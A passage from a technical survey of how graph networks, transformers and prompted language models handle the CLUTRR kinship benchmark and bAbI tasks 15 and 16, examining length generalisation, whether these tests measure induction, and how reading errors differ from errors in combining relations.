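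After training on chains of two to four facts, the Edge Transformer scored 92.1% on chains of ten. Bergen and colleagues then removed parts of the design. The score fell to 75.2% when the value for each triangle came from only one of its two links, and to 78.7% when the attention weight ignored the link from *l* to *j*. Giving each layer its own weights lowered the score only slightly, to 90.2%. These results suggest that combining two relations through a shared person helps the network. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) later formally justified using the design for systematic generalisation.

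When trained only on chains of two and three facts, however, the network scored 58.1% on chains of ten. This training set had 35,000 stories, compared with 15,000 in the other training set, and chains of two already cover every rule, so neither a lack of data nor missing rules can explain the score. A network that works on many pairs in parallel may need training examples that require combining two inferred relations. A chain of three never requires this, because one of the two relations can always be a stated fact. A chain of four is the shortest that can be solved by joining the first pair of facts, joining the second pair and then combining the results.

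The drawback of the design is that computation grows with the cube of the number of people, so doubling the number of people takes eight times as much computation.

### Choosing which pair to merge

*Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* presents NCRL, the network that follows the pen-and-paper method most directly. It takes the chain as a list of relations and slides a window two or three relations wide along it. A recurrent network turns each window into a vector, and another part scores how likely the relations in the window are to form a meaningful unit. For Clara's chain at the third step, the window "daughter, brother" should score higher than "brother, daughter".

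The network then replaces the chosen window with a weighted mixture of the known relations. If none fits, it can keep the window's own vector as a temporary relation. It repeats these steps until the chain is reduced to one relation. Training uses only the final answers, so the network must learn both the rules and a good order for applying them.

The table gives percentage accuracy on chains of ten facts. The Edge Transformer's scores come from its own paper, and the others come from the comparison in the NCRL paper.

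| System | Trained on | Accuracy at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 2–4 facts | 68 |
| Transformer | 2–4 facts | 70 |
| LSTM | 2–4 facts | 78 |
| Conditional Theorem Provers | 2–4 facts | 90–95 |
| Edge Transformer | 2–3 facts | 58 |
| Edge Transformer | 2–4 facts | 92 |
| NCRL | 2–4 facts | 97 |
| R5 | 2–4 facts | 98 |

R5 also merges relations in pairs, but it learns by trial and error and makes a single choice each time instead of mixing several options. The top systems' scores varied by two to nine points between runs, so their ranking means little. The gap between them and the general-purpose networks is much larger.

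The LSTM's 78% is surprising for a network not designed to handle graphs. Minervini and colleagues noticed that LSTMs did unusually well in all their experiments. An LSTM's running summary of the facts could store the relation between the first person and the latest one. If the facts arrive in the order of the chain, this would be the pen-and-paper method with a fixed order. It would fail on chains that can't be solved in that order, and small errors in the summary would accumulate.

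### Sixty-two rules

In November 2026, Mohsenvand removed the remaining errors on long chains. His network also keeps a record for each pair of people and updates it through a third person, but the record consists of twenty bits, one for each relation. Because each bit is either on or off, small inaccuracies can't build up from one step to the next. The network learns its rule table from the answers to two-fact stories alone, then applies the frozen table repeatedly to longer chains.

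In each of six runs, the network learned exactly the benchmark's 62 gendered rules. When trained on stories with two to four facts, it correctly answered all 826 test stories with five to ten facts. On the full test set, it got 1,039 of 1,048 stories right, missing only the nine ambiguous ones, which were all short. When trained only on stories with two or three facts, where the Edge Transformer had done poorly, it got 1,139 of 1,146 right.

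Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions on the test stories before settling on the final one, because the validation stories contained only short chains and didn't reveal the problem. The first version switched on all 8,000 conceivable rules and got 6.7% right. The second learned the 62 true rules along with about 60 to 70 false ones, and scored around 98% on one split but only about 80% on the other. The third learned fewer false rules on the second split but more on the first, where its score dropped to between 47% and 63%. The fourth learned exactly the right table, and the final version gave nearly the same results.

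The test stories therefore helped shape the design, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the method would work as well on an unfamiliar set of rules. But the result for CLUTRR itself doesn't depend only on the score, because anyone can compare the learned table with the benchmark's rules. A network that applies the correct table exactly will also answer longer chains correctly, as long as the rules allow only one answer.

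### Transformers that write proofs

All these systems have a built-in step for combining two relations. Gontier and colleagues tried to teach this step to an ordinary transformer by having it write out its reasoning. The model read a story and a question, then generated a proof in English, one step per sentence, followed by an answer. In a typical step, the model writes that since Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Betty's grandson, Florence is Betty's granddaughter.

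Gontier et al. (2020) trained small transformers, with 2.5 or 3.5 million parameters, on 300,000 stories with two, four or six facts. Some stories used a few fixed sentence patterns and others used CLUTRR's crowd-written prose. One model gave only an answer, and the others also wrote a proof. A forward proof begins with the stated facts and ends with the answer, while a backward proof begins with the answer and then justifies it. Each could be short, with only the necessary steps, or long, with every fact the model could derive.

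With the fixed sentence patterns, most of the models could answer questions with three or five facts, which lay between the training lengths, but none extended well to seven or more. With the crowd-written prose, they failed at both the in-between and the longer lengths. The models did worse on proofs than on answers. A program checked every step of the proofs, and the models had trouble writing valid ones at any length missing from training, including three and five.

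The model that wrote no proof often gave better answers than those that did, at least with the simple sentences. Invalid proofs may have led the other models to wrong answers. To test this, Gontier and colleagues supplied the correct proof. Accuracy improved on the lengths seen in training and those in between, but it still declined on longer ones, even though the model only had to copy the answer from the text.

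Gontier and colleagues proposed that the transformers relied on where in the text the answer usually appeared. That fits the better results with backward proofs, which put the answer in the first sentence however long the proof is. It also means that some errors on long chains came from handling longer text rather than from combining relations. When a model answered correctly after an invalid proof, it evidently hadn't reached the answer by the steps it wrote down. The researchers warned that such proofs could mislead users into thinking they had an explanation.

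Preliminary tests with a 145-million-parameter model and with GPT-2 either led to similar conclusions or needed more work. All of these models are tiny by present standards, so the experiment is better evidence of how transformers can fail on longer proofs than of whether current ones do.

### From graphs to language models

In the graph results, several networks learned kinship rules from short examples and applied them to chains more than twice as long. This counters the general objection that neural networks can only repeat patterns of the size they have seen. The graph attention network's decline shows that having the facts already organized isn't enough. The successful networks also had a mechanism, built in by their designers, for reusing a step that combines two relations.

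A standard language model has no separate vector for each pair of people and no built-in procedure for merging relations. It might learn an equivalent method from its training text, but an Edge Transformer's success isn't evidence that it has. The language model also has to find the relations in the prose before it can combine them. Minervini and colleagues left text input as an open problem for their prover, and in 2019 the text models came close to the graph network when the test stories reused wording from training. A language model could therefore score low on CLUTRR because it fails to find the relations in the text, even if it combines relations well.

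A high score is also hard to interpret, because a general language model may have seen the tested sequence of relations in training. With a graph network, researchers know every sequence in the training set and can make sure that the test sequences are new. They usually can't check this for a general language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about families. The model may solve a chain of ten facts by a method that works at any length, but the score alone can't establish that the combination was new to it.

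## Whether the two tests measure induction

Sinha and colleagues presented CLUTRR as a benchmark for inductive reasoning, and Weston and colleagues called bAbI task 16 "basic induction". The labels refer to different kinds of inference, and neither fits every model. CLUTRR requires induction from a network that has to learn the kinship rules, but much less from a language model that already knows them. Task 16 nearly reverses this pattern, requiring more induction from the language model than from the network.

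### Three meanings of "inductive"

*Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of how language models reason, describes inductive reasoning as *defeasible*, which means that new information could overturn its conclusions. Task 16 fits this description because it requires *projection*, the step from a known case to a new one:

*a* is of kind *K* and has colour *C*; *b* is also of kind *K*; so *b* probably has colour *C*

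If the story added that all swans have the same colour, Greg's colour would follow by deduction, although the reader would still look up the same three facts. A network trained on task 16 is a borderline case. No story states such a rule, but after 1,000 solved questions the network has learned to copy the colour of another animal of the same kind. It learned this by induction but only has to apply it in the test. A language model given the task for the first time has to determine whether one white swan is enough evidence that another is white.

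The second meaning is *rule learning*, in which the learner looks for general rules that explain a set of solved examples and also answer new questions correctly. Inductive logic programming does this, and Sinha and colleagues designed CLUTRR around it.

How much induction CLUTRR requires is debatable. Every two-link combination stays in the training set, so solved two-fact stories show each rule directly. A network could store the 62 gendered combinations in a table. By the definition above, the table would count as a set of learned rules because it works for new families, but the network would never have inferred a rule that its examples didn't show directly. Mohsenvand's network, the clearest success at rule learning on CLUTRR, learned exactly those 62 combinations and stored them in such a table.

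In graph learning, "inductive" describes how researchers divide the data. If *E* is the set of people in the stories, the setting is inductive when

*E*(training) ∩ *E*(test) = ∅

so that nobody in the test appeared in training. In the opposite setting, called *transductive*, a model answers new questions about people it already knows, as Hinton's network did with its 24 relatives. Sinha and colleagues use "inductive" in this sense too, when they contrast CLUTRR with earlier benchmarks about fixed sets of people or things. But a program with handwritten kinship rules can handle any number of new families by deduction alone, so success in an inductive setting doesn't require inductive reasoning.

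Reused names make this third definition less clear-cut. The name Kenneth may appear in both the training and the test stories, but it refers to a different man with different relatives each time, so the setting is still inductive. However, a model that had learned to associate the name with certain answers would carry that association into the test.

### What a language model already knows

The argument that CLUTRR doesn't test rule learning in prompted models has five premises:

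1. Rule learning means inferring a rule one didn't have, from solved examples.
2. A network that starts with random weights has no kinship rules, and CLUTRR's stories don't state any, so the network can only get them from solved training stories.
3. A general language model has learned from a great deal of text about families, and can already state that a father's father is a grandfather.
4. A prompt that consists of one story and one question contains no solved examples.
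5. The answer follows necessarily from the facts of the story and the kinship rules.

The first two premises imply that a trained network has to learn rules to succeed, but the first, third and fourth imply that a prompted model doesn't learn any. It reads the story, recalls the rules and deduces the answer.

In the CLUTRR paper, for example, Sinha and colleagues write that a reader can tell "with reasonable certainty" that the father of Bob's mother is Bob's grandfather. This is completely certain to anyone who knows what "grandfather" means, so the problem is inductive only for a learner that doesn't.

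The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because some of CLUTRR's rules are not always true of real families. Six of the sixteen are true by definition in ordinary English: those for a child's child, a parent's parent, a child's spouse, a spouse's parent, a sibling's child and a parent's sibling. A seventh, that a parent's child is a sibling, is also true if half-siblings count and the two people are different. The other nine can fail. For example, a spouse's child may be a stepchild, a sibling's parent may be no relation, and a child's uncle may be a brother-in-law.

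A prompted model therefore has to work out which conventions the benchmark follows. In one published example, ChatGPT read that a man had a wife and a daughter, and called the daughter his wife's stepdaughter. The answer marked correct was "daughter". The story gave no reason to assume a second marriage, but it didn't rule one out. Choosing between the two answers takes a non-deductive judgement about what the question's author probably meant. Still, this judgement is a small part of the task, and a sentence in the prompt about remarriage and half-siblings would remove much of the need for it.

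The fourth premise fails if the prompt includes worked examples. A model could infer from one solved story that a man's daughter is also his wife's daughter, and use that convention in the next story. This is rule learning, but it is limited. A three-fact story uses only two rules, so five such stories can demonstrate at most ten of the 62 gendered rules, and the model has to supply the rest from memory.

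These objections show that CLUTRR still involves some induction when the model is prompted. But it isn't a good measure of induction, because a model can fail for many other reasons, such as misreading the story or losing track of a long chain.

### How ChatGPT came to be "weak at induction"

Soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers tested it on 30 questions from each test, classing bAbI task 16 and CLUTRR as inductive. Given only the story and the question, ChatGPT answered 19 of 30 correctly on bAbI task 15, the deductive task, and none on task 16. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to ask for a reasonable inference, by deductive reasoning for task 15 and inductive reasoning for task 16, and the scores rose to 28 and 20. ChatGPT also got 28 of 30 on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that they classed as deductive, but only 13 of 30 on CLUTRR. They concluded that it was worse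 at induction than at deduction.

The score of zero is too low to be the result of guessing, since someone choosing among four colours at random would get all 30 questions wrong only about once in 5,600 attempts. ChatGPT usually replied that the story didn't specify the colour, which is the right answer if the question is what the facts guarantee. GPT-4 also scored zero with the plain question. With the rewritten prompt, which asked it to go beyond the stated facts, it got 25 of 30, almost the same as its 26 on task 15. The plain question mainly measured whether the models would go beyond those facts without being asked.

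The rewritten prompt for task 16 also told the model that the most recent fact was correct. This instruction was presumably meant for the ambiguous stories, but the marked answers don't follow that rule, as in the story about Brian and three other lions. Only about two in 30 questions are ambiguous, so the mismatch can't account for most of ChatGPT's ten remaining errors.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, used larger samples. They gave ChatGPT 1,000 questions from each of the two bAbI tasks and the whole CLUTRR test set. They gave two other early models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's BARD, 100 questions from each. An updated version of the paper adds four newer models. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without being shown worked examples.

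| Model | Task 15 (filed as deduction) | Task 16 (filed as induction) | CLUTRR (filed as induction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 85 | 84 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 38 | 17 | 22 |
| BARD | 79 | 73 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 89 | 92 | 39 |
| Mistral | 59 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude | 97 | 80 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 91 | 33 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that the early models did best at deduction and mostly struggled with induction. They suggested that induction is harder because a model has to extract high-level rules from the given facts. That can't explain the CLUTRR scores in the table, because a single family story contains no examples to extract a kinship rule from.

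The table also provides little evidence that the two "inductive" tests measure the same ability. Text-davinci-003 scored 84% on one and 6% on the other. It did equally well at deduction and induction on the two bAbI tasks, which are much more alike in wording and length, and Llama 3.1 did slightly better at induction. ChatGPT's 17% on task 16 is again below the 25% expected from guessing, so ChatGPT may again have declined to answer many questions.

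GPT-4 answered 28 of 30 CLUTRR questions correctly in the first evaluation but only 33% in the second. The most likely reason is chain length. The examples printed in the first evaluation have only two facts, while a full CLUTRR test set has chains of up to ten. Longer chains need more steps but use the same kinship rules, so if GPT-4 had lacked the rules, it would have failed on the short stories too.

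Correct answers didn't always come with correct explanations. On task 16, text-davinci-003 answered 84% of the questions correctly, but gave both a correct answer and a correct explanation for only 67%. For BARD, the figures were 73% and 58%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, or the models may have explained a sound inference badly.

Xu and colleagues also gave the models solved examples, which should help if models can learn the conventions from them. On CLUTRR, text-davinci-003's score rose from 6% to 23% with one example but was 20% with three. ChatGPT's score fell from 22% to 20% with one example and to 13% with three. On task 16, three examples lowered the scores of all three early models. The examples showed questions and answers without reasoning, so a model could have learned the answer format from them more easily than a rule. The results are weak evidence that a few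 examples make CLUTRR a test of rule learning again.

López Espejel, Ettifouri and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-3.5, GPT-4, or BARD?*, criticised the first evaluation for giving too little detail about its procedure and prompts, and published their own samples. They tested three models on eleven datasets and found "limited proficiency" in inductive, mathematical and multi-hop reasoning. Prompts they designed improved all three models' results. Their example of induction is a person who has an allergic reaction every time they eat shrimp and concludes that they are allergic to shrimp. This inference goes from several observations to a general rule, whereas a CLUTRR question without worked examples goes from particular facts about a family to another particular fact.

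Researchers classified the tasks inconsistently from the start. Xu and colleagues give an example in which James and Sophia are black crows, Emily is a crow, and the question is what colour Emily is. They call this "mixed-form" reasoning because it requires an induction about crows and then a deduction about Emily. That description also fits task 16 well, but they classify task 16 as plain induction. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) reverses the labels of the two bAbI tasks, listing task 15 as inductive and task 16 as deductive. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (2023) repeats the first evaluation's finding that ChatGPT was better at deductive than inductive reasoning, and presents it as a general fact about ChatGPT. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that ChatGPT tended not to infer one animal's colour from another's and often gave the wrong answer about family relations.

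Researchers can learn more from tasks 15 and 16 by having the model write down its intermediate steps, as in the 2022 Selection-Inference system. For task 15, the facts the model selects should include a general statement, such as one about mice. For task 16, they can only be about individual animals, so any general statement about lions has to come from the model. A reader can then see whether the model wrote such a rule or just copied a colour. The written steps might not match the process that produced the answer, but they at least distinguish a failure to find the right animals from a failure to generalise.

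### Finding a rule and using it

Chen, Sætre and Miyao (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Inductive Reasoning Capabilities and Problem Solving*, tested the two steps separately. Their three tasks involve sorting 30 polygons into groups by number of sides, colour and material; ordering a list of colours by an arbitrary ranking; and replacing each letter of a sentence with the one three places later in the alphabet. They tested *rules application* by stating the rules in the prompt and asking for the result, and *rules induction* by showing the result and asking for the rules. The table shows how often GPT-4 got a whole problem right without worked examples.

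| Task | Using given rules, % correct | Finding the rules, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping polygons | 95.3 | 74.3 |
| Ordering colours | 24.4 | 96.6 |
| Shifting letters | 30.6 | 17.1 |

GPT-4 was better at using rules than at finding them in two of the tasks, but far better at finding them in the colour task. The design of that task probably explains much of the gap, because a sorted list almost displays the ranking, while sorting a long list by an unfamiliar ranking takes many steps. Even so, the results are evidence against a general weakness at induction. They also show why a single score is hard to interpret when a task requires both finding a rule and using it. A model that found the ranking but sorted badly would seem not to have learned the rule.

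*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) applies the same separation to CLUTRR. It reports a manual check of a language model's chain-of-thought errors on the task, in which incorrect rules accounted for 65% of the errors. This qualifies the third premise above, that language models have already learned the kinship rules. A model may state a rule correctly when asked but write a wrong one in the middle of a problem. That is a failure of recall, and it doesn't show that the model is bad at inferring new rules.

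The *Hypotheses-to-Theories* method has two stages. In the first, the model answers training questions and writes down the rules it uses, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) describes how the program filters the rules by *coverage*, roughly how often a rule comes up, and *confidence*, how often the answers that use it are right. Suppose the rule "a daughter's brother is a son" appears in 50 answers, of which 45 are right. Its confidence is 90%, so the program would probably keep it. The program would remove "a daughter's brother is a nephew" if it appeared in four answers, all wrong. In the second stage, the remaining rules are put in the prompt as a library, and the model has to retrieve one for each step of a new problem.

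The first stage has to cover many questions because the program cannot identify which step made an answer wrong. The confidence assigned to a good rule falls whenever the rule appears alongside a bad one, and these errors average out only over many answers.

In this method, the solved examples determine which rules are kept, and they can also convey the benchmark's conventions. If the model keeps writing "stepdaughter" where the answer is "daughter", the filter will remove the rule responsible. But the candidate rules come from the model, which has already learned much about families, so the method combines induction with correcting errors in that knowledge. Replacing the kinship terms with invented words would make it easier to tell the two apart.

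### Learning rules about trains

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of prior knowledge by generating a new rule for every task. A program chooses a hidden rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a long car. It then creates trains with random properties and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound. From the trains and their labels, the model has to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that separates the two groups. The tasks have twenty levels of difficulty, from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

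Another program runs the model's rule on the trains and accepts any rule that classifies all of them correctly, even if it differs from the hidden one. This is fairer than the scoring of task 16, which accepts only one colour even when the story supports two. But the program checks the rule only against trains the model has already seen. A needlessly specific rule can pass even if it would misclassify the next train, so the score measures whether a model can find a rule that fits the given trains, not whether that rule generalizes. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

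The best models of 2025 did less well on the harder levels. GPT-5 solved 100%, 90%, 72% and 46% of the tasks in the four difficulty bands, from easiest to hardest. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 70%, 7%, 0% and 0%. After Helff and colleagues trained this Llama model on thousands of tasks with the hidden rules as the correct answers, it solved 96%, 54%, 18% and 5%.

They also tested the model on CLUTRR before and after this training, which contained nothing about families. Its average accuracy over the six standard splits rose from 25.5% to 32.1%. The last column of the table gives results for a model of about the same size that writes long chains of thought.

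| CLUTRR split | Llama before, % | Llama after, % | DeepSeek-R1 8B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, 2–3 facts in training | 10.2 | 19.1 | 24.0 |
| Generalisation, 2–4 facts in training | 9.5 | 16.4 | 25.0 |
| Robustness, clean training stories | 29.1 | 35.6 | 26.0 |
| Robustness, supporting noise in training | 43.2 | 45.2 | 23.0 |
| Robustness, irrelevant noise in training | 31.3 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
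| Robustness, disconnected noise in training | 29.7 | 41.6 | 18.0 |

The Llama model improved on every split, but its long-chain scores in the first two rows remained low, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on both. On the other four splits, whose chains have only two or three facts, the trained Llama model scored much higher than DeepSeek-R1 and used about 11,000 output tokens in total, compared with 8.1 million.

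Helff and colleagues regard CLUTRR as an inductive test and the gain as evidence that the training improved inductive reasoning in general. Practice in finding rules could well have this effect. But if the main argument above is right, the Llama model already knew most of the kinship rules, and its difficulty was not in finding new ones. It may have become better at keeping track of many relations between people or things, which would help with deduction just as much.

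The results on other tests fit this broader explanation. After the same training, the model's score on high-school statistics questions rose from 42.6% to 59.7%, and its scores on two tests of deductive reasoning rose by 0.9 and 5.2 points. Helff and colleagues suggest that the habits it learned carry over to deductive and knowledge-based questions. The benefit for CLUTRR also varied between models. When they trained Qwen3-8B, another small language model, in a similar way, its accuracy on the easier train tasks improved considerably, but its average on CLUTRR rose only from 19.6% to 20.6%.

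## Reading the story versus combining the relations

A model that gets a CLUTRR question wrong may have misread a sentence, or it may have read every sentence correctly and then combined the facts wrongly. Its score doesn't reveal which. Suppose a model reads each fact correctly with probability *q*, gets each combining step right with probability *p*, and makes its errors independently. It then solves a chain of *k* facts with probability

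*q*^*k* × *p*^(*k* − 1)

A model that reads every fact correctly but has 95% accuracy at each of the nine combining steps solves 63% of ten-fact chains. If it instead reads each fact with 95% accuracy and combines them perfectly, it solves 60%. Lower accuracy on longer chains could therefore come from either stage, and researchers have to change one stage while keeping the other fixed to tell which is responsible.

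### The same puzzles in easier wording

In 2019, Sinha and colleagues separated reading the story from combining the relations by making the reading easier. Their standard test stories use wording that never occurs in training. For one experiment, they kept only a fifth of the crowd-written paraphrases and used the same ones in training and testing. The test still included new sequences of relations, but no unfamiliar sentences. All the text models now scored close to the graph attention network, whether trained on chains of up to three facts or up to four. The researchers concluded that unfamiliar prose had caused the low scores in the main experiment.

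This explains the gap between the text models and the graph network, but not why the graph network also got worse on longer chains. The change may also have made the relations easier to combine. Many paraphrases cover two or three facts at once. In one, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd. A model that saw this passage often in training could learn that the father in the park is also the father of the man who is phoned, and skip the step through Frank. Similarly, according to the paper's appendix, models tend to "exploit the underlying language layer" to reach the right answer.

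In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues replaced the crowd-written prose with simple sentences like those in bAbI and repeated the noise tests. They trained and tested each model on the same kind of noise, with chains of two or three facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the crowd-written prose and then with the simple sentences.

| Model | Supporting noise | Irrelevant noise | Disconnected noise |
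|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 67 → 96 | 51 → 89 | 57 → 91 |
| LSTM with averaging | 66 → 96 | 52 → 86 | 57 → 91 |
| Relation network | 68 → 97 | 50 → 74 | 45 → 80 |
| MAC | 65 → 97 | 56 → 78 | 40 → 71 |
| Frozen BERT | 32 → 75 | 25 → 61 | 17 → 49 |
| BERT-LSTM | 57 → 88 | 53 → 83 | 47 → 79 |
| Graph attention network (no text) | 98 | 93 | 96 |

The simpler wording raised scores by 22 to 43 points. With supporting noise, four of the text models came within two points of the graph network.

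Difficulty reading the stories can't explain some of the remaining errors. After training on plain stories with irrelevant noise, the LSTM with attention scored 89% on more stories of that kind but only 63% on plain stories without noise, where the graph network scored 92%. The stories without noise contain the same sort of sentences and fewer of them, so they can't have been harder to read. The LSTM had probably learned a procedure that relied on the extra facts.

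### Giving the combining to a program

The opposite approach is to use a language model only to translate the story into facts, which a separate program then combines. Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-3 and a logic solver. Since the solver applies its handwritten rules without error, an answer marked wrong must be due to a mistake in the translation, the rules or the label.

On bAbI they also had GPT-3 answer the questions itself, which allows a direct comparison. The scores are in per cent.

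| bAbI task | GPT-3 answers, after worked examples | GPT-3 answers with a chain of thought | GPT-3 translates, solver answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: two supporting facts | 60.8 | 72.2 | 100 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 39.6 | 54.1 | 100 |
| 15: deduction | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 16: induction | 90.8 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 19: path-finding | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |

GPT-3 could evidently read these stories, because the facts it extracted were enough for the solver to get a perfect score. When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, most of its errors must have come from selecting and combining the facts. The comparison favours the solver a little, since translating one sentence at a time is easier than processing a whole story at once. But that could hardly explain gaps of 46 to 79 points on tasks 3 and 19.

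CLUTRR's prose was harder for GPT-3 to translate. Yang and colleagues generated 400 stories with the corrected code, and their system gave the marked answer for 363. They traced 16 of the other 37 to faulty data, 21 to GPT-3's translations, and none to the step that combined the relations. In one of the mistranslated stories, Watt and Celestine ask their mother whether they can play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded one of the two children as the other's mother. The researchers tested only robustness to noise, on short chains, because their rules work for any sequence of relations, but longer stories would have given GPT-3 more sentences to misread.

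### What one misread link does

The story about Brett, Frank, Boyd and Jim shows how a reading error passes through such a system. In the story, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother, and Jim is Boyd's son. The first row below shows the correct reading. Each of the other rows shows the result of applying CLUTRR's rules correctly after one invented reading error.

| Reading error | Chain from Brett to Jim | Answer |
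|---|---|---|
| None | son, brother, son | Grandson |
| Jim is Boyd's brother | son, brother, brother | Son |
| Frank is Brett's father | father, brother, son | None, since no rule covers an uncle's son or a father's nephew |
| The link between Frank and Boyd is missing | Broken | None |
| Jim is a girl | son, brother, daughter | Granddaughter |
| Jim is also Frank's brother | son, brother, son; and son, brother | Grandson and son |

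Two of these errors leave the system without an answer, so a user would notice the failure. Taking Jim for Boyd's brother is harder to notice, because "son" looks like any other answer. The last error adds a false fact to three true ones, which creates a shorter path to a wrong answer. Systems differ considerably in how they handle such extra links.

### A reader that learns from the answers

Yang and colleagues' system used hand-written rules, and its solver had to treat each extracted fact as true. DSR-LM, introduced in *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming*, learns its rules and attaches a probability to every fact. A small language model called RoBERTa reads the story in overlapping windows of one to three sentences. For each pair of people in a window, it assigns probabilities to twenty relations and to the possibility that the text states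 none. A symbolic program then multiplies the probabilities along each derivation. If Rich is Dorothy's brother with probability 0.9 and Anne is Rich's daughter with probability 0.8, Anne is Dorothy's niece with probability 0.72. The calculation is differentiable, so errors in the final answer can be used to train both the language model and the rules, without labels for the facts in the stories.

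The rules start as guesses from a language model, which completes phrases such as "Mary's brother's daughter is her ...". GPT-3 guessed only 62% of the composition rules correctly. Training then adjusts the weight of each rule. Of the 92 rules with the highest weights after training, 70 matched rules on a list of 92 that the researchers had written by hand.

The researchers replaced each stage with a correct version to find which one was weak. All three systems below were trained on chains of two and three facts.

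| Facts | Rules | Test chains | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the text | Learned | 2–10 | 61.0 |
| Read from the text | Handwritten | 2–10 | 61.3 |
| Taken from the true graph | Learned | 4–10 | 98.8 |

Reading was clearly the weak stage of this system. Giving it the correct facts from the true graph added 38 points, even though that test left out the shortest chains, while handwritten rules added less than half a point.

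Tested by itself, the reader identified 84.7% of single relations correctly. It once labeled Christopher and Guillermina as husband and wife, although they were having a father-daughter dance. If one such error always ruined the answer, the system would solve about 40% of chains of two to ten facts, weighting each length equally. It solved 61%, so it must have recovered from many misreadings. Overlapping windows may help because the reader processes some pairs more than once. A relation it ranks second can also still be used in a derivation.

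Consistency checks during training also improved accuracy, which fell to 51.5% without them. The checks penalize the system if, for example, it makes A the father of B without making B the son or daughter of A.

### Following every path

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) introduces Path-of-Thoughts, a method that needs no training. A general language model lists the people in the story, their genders, their relations and the two people in the question. A search then finds every path between those two. Either the language model or a logic program with the handwritten rules of Yang and colleagues works out a relation for each path separately.

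They used the test file from the split that trains on chains of two to four facts. The file has 1,048 stories, with chains of two to ten facts. They removed the brackets that mark people's names in the data and wrote the question out in words, so the model also had to work out whom the question was about. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a single run.

| Language model | Asked directly | Chain of thought, after worked examples | Path-of-Thoughts, model combines | Path-of-Thoughts, logic program combines |
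|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 57.6 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 57.4 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 28.6 | 55.2 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 73.2 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

The 73.2% for GPT-5 comes from a plain question with no worked examples. Showing it solved stories first lowered the score to 67.4%.

GPT-5's results at minimal effort are strong evidence that it failed to combine the relations. Using the facts that GPT-5 extracted, the logic program answered 65% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 29% correctly when asked directly. It didn't lack the rules, because it did almost as well as the logic program once it had a path to follow. It probably failed because it answered without working through the steps. At medium effort, where it could reason at length before answering, the logic program no longer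 improved the score. Most of its remaining errors must therefore come from misreading the story or from faults in the benchmark's labels.

Selecting the right facts is a separate difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues left out the path search and gave GPT-4o all the extracted facts, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 50.7%. The logic program's accuracy barely changed, falling from 67.7% to 67.2%. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect on 2,307 CLUTRR questions whose rules are unambiguous. Six language models were 3.2 to 6.1 points more accurate with a compact selection of facts than with all the facts of the story, and a seventh was 0.6 points less accurate.

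The scoring of Path-of-Thoughts is generous when different paths lead to different relations. The system may return all of them, and the response counts as correct if the marked answer is among them. With the false link between Frank and Jim, it would return both "grandson" and "son" and get full credit. In a test with GPT-4o and the logic program, using only the shortest path reduced the number of correct answers by about 30 out of 1,048 stories, or three points. Some of that drop is probably because the system could give only one answer. In another 39 stories, the search found no path, as happens when the reader misses the link between Frank and Boyd.

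Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the older system, in which the solver receives all the extracted facts together. With GPT-5, it scored 44.0% at medium effort and 2.3% at minimal effort. GPT-5 can't have misread nearly every story, since the facts it extracted for Path-of-Thoughts at minimal effort supported a score of 65%. It may have written its facts in a form the solver couldn't use, or included contradictions that left the solver without an answer. A hybrid system can therefore score low for reasons that have little to do with reading or combining.

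### Repairing the wrong steps

*Reason Popper-ly* tests newer models and gives separate scores for short and long chains. It compares three conditions:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers by itself.
2. The model only extracts the stated facts. A program finds the shortest path between the two people and combines the relations with a rule table.
3. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program uses the rule table to correct wrong steps before the model answers.

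In the third condition, the model labels each step as stated or inferred and cites the earlier steps it used. Suppose it writes that Brett is Frank's father and Boyd is Frank's brother, so Boyd is Brett's uncle. The program reverses the first fact to make Frank Brett's son, then looks up "son, brother" in its table and finds "son". It changes the conclusion to say that Boyd is Brett's son, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. This repeats until the program finds no more violations. If the table has no entry for a pair of relations, the program leaves the step unchanged.

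The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the shortest and longest chains.

| Model | Alone, 2–3 facts | Alone, 8–10 | Extraction and rule table, 2–3 | Extraction and rule table, 8–10 | Repaired steps, 2–3 | Repaired steps, 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5 | 18.7 | 63.9 | 33.5 | 70.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57.0 | 19.1 | 75.1 | 46.7 | 73.2 | 61.9 |
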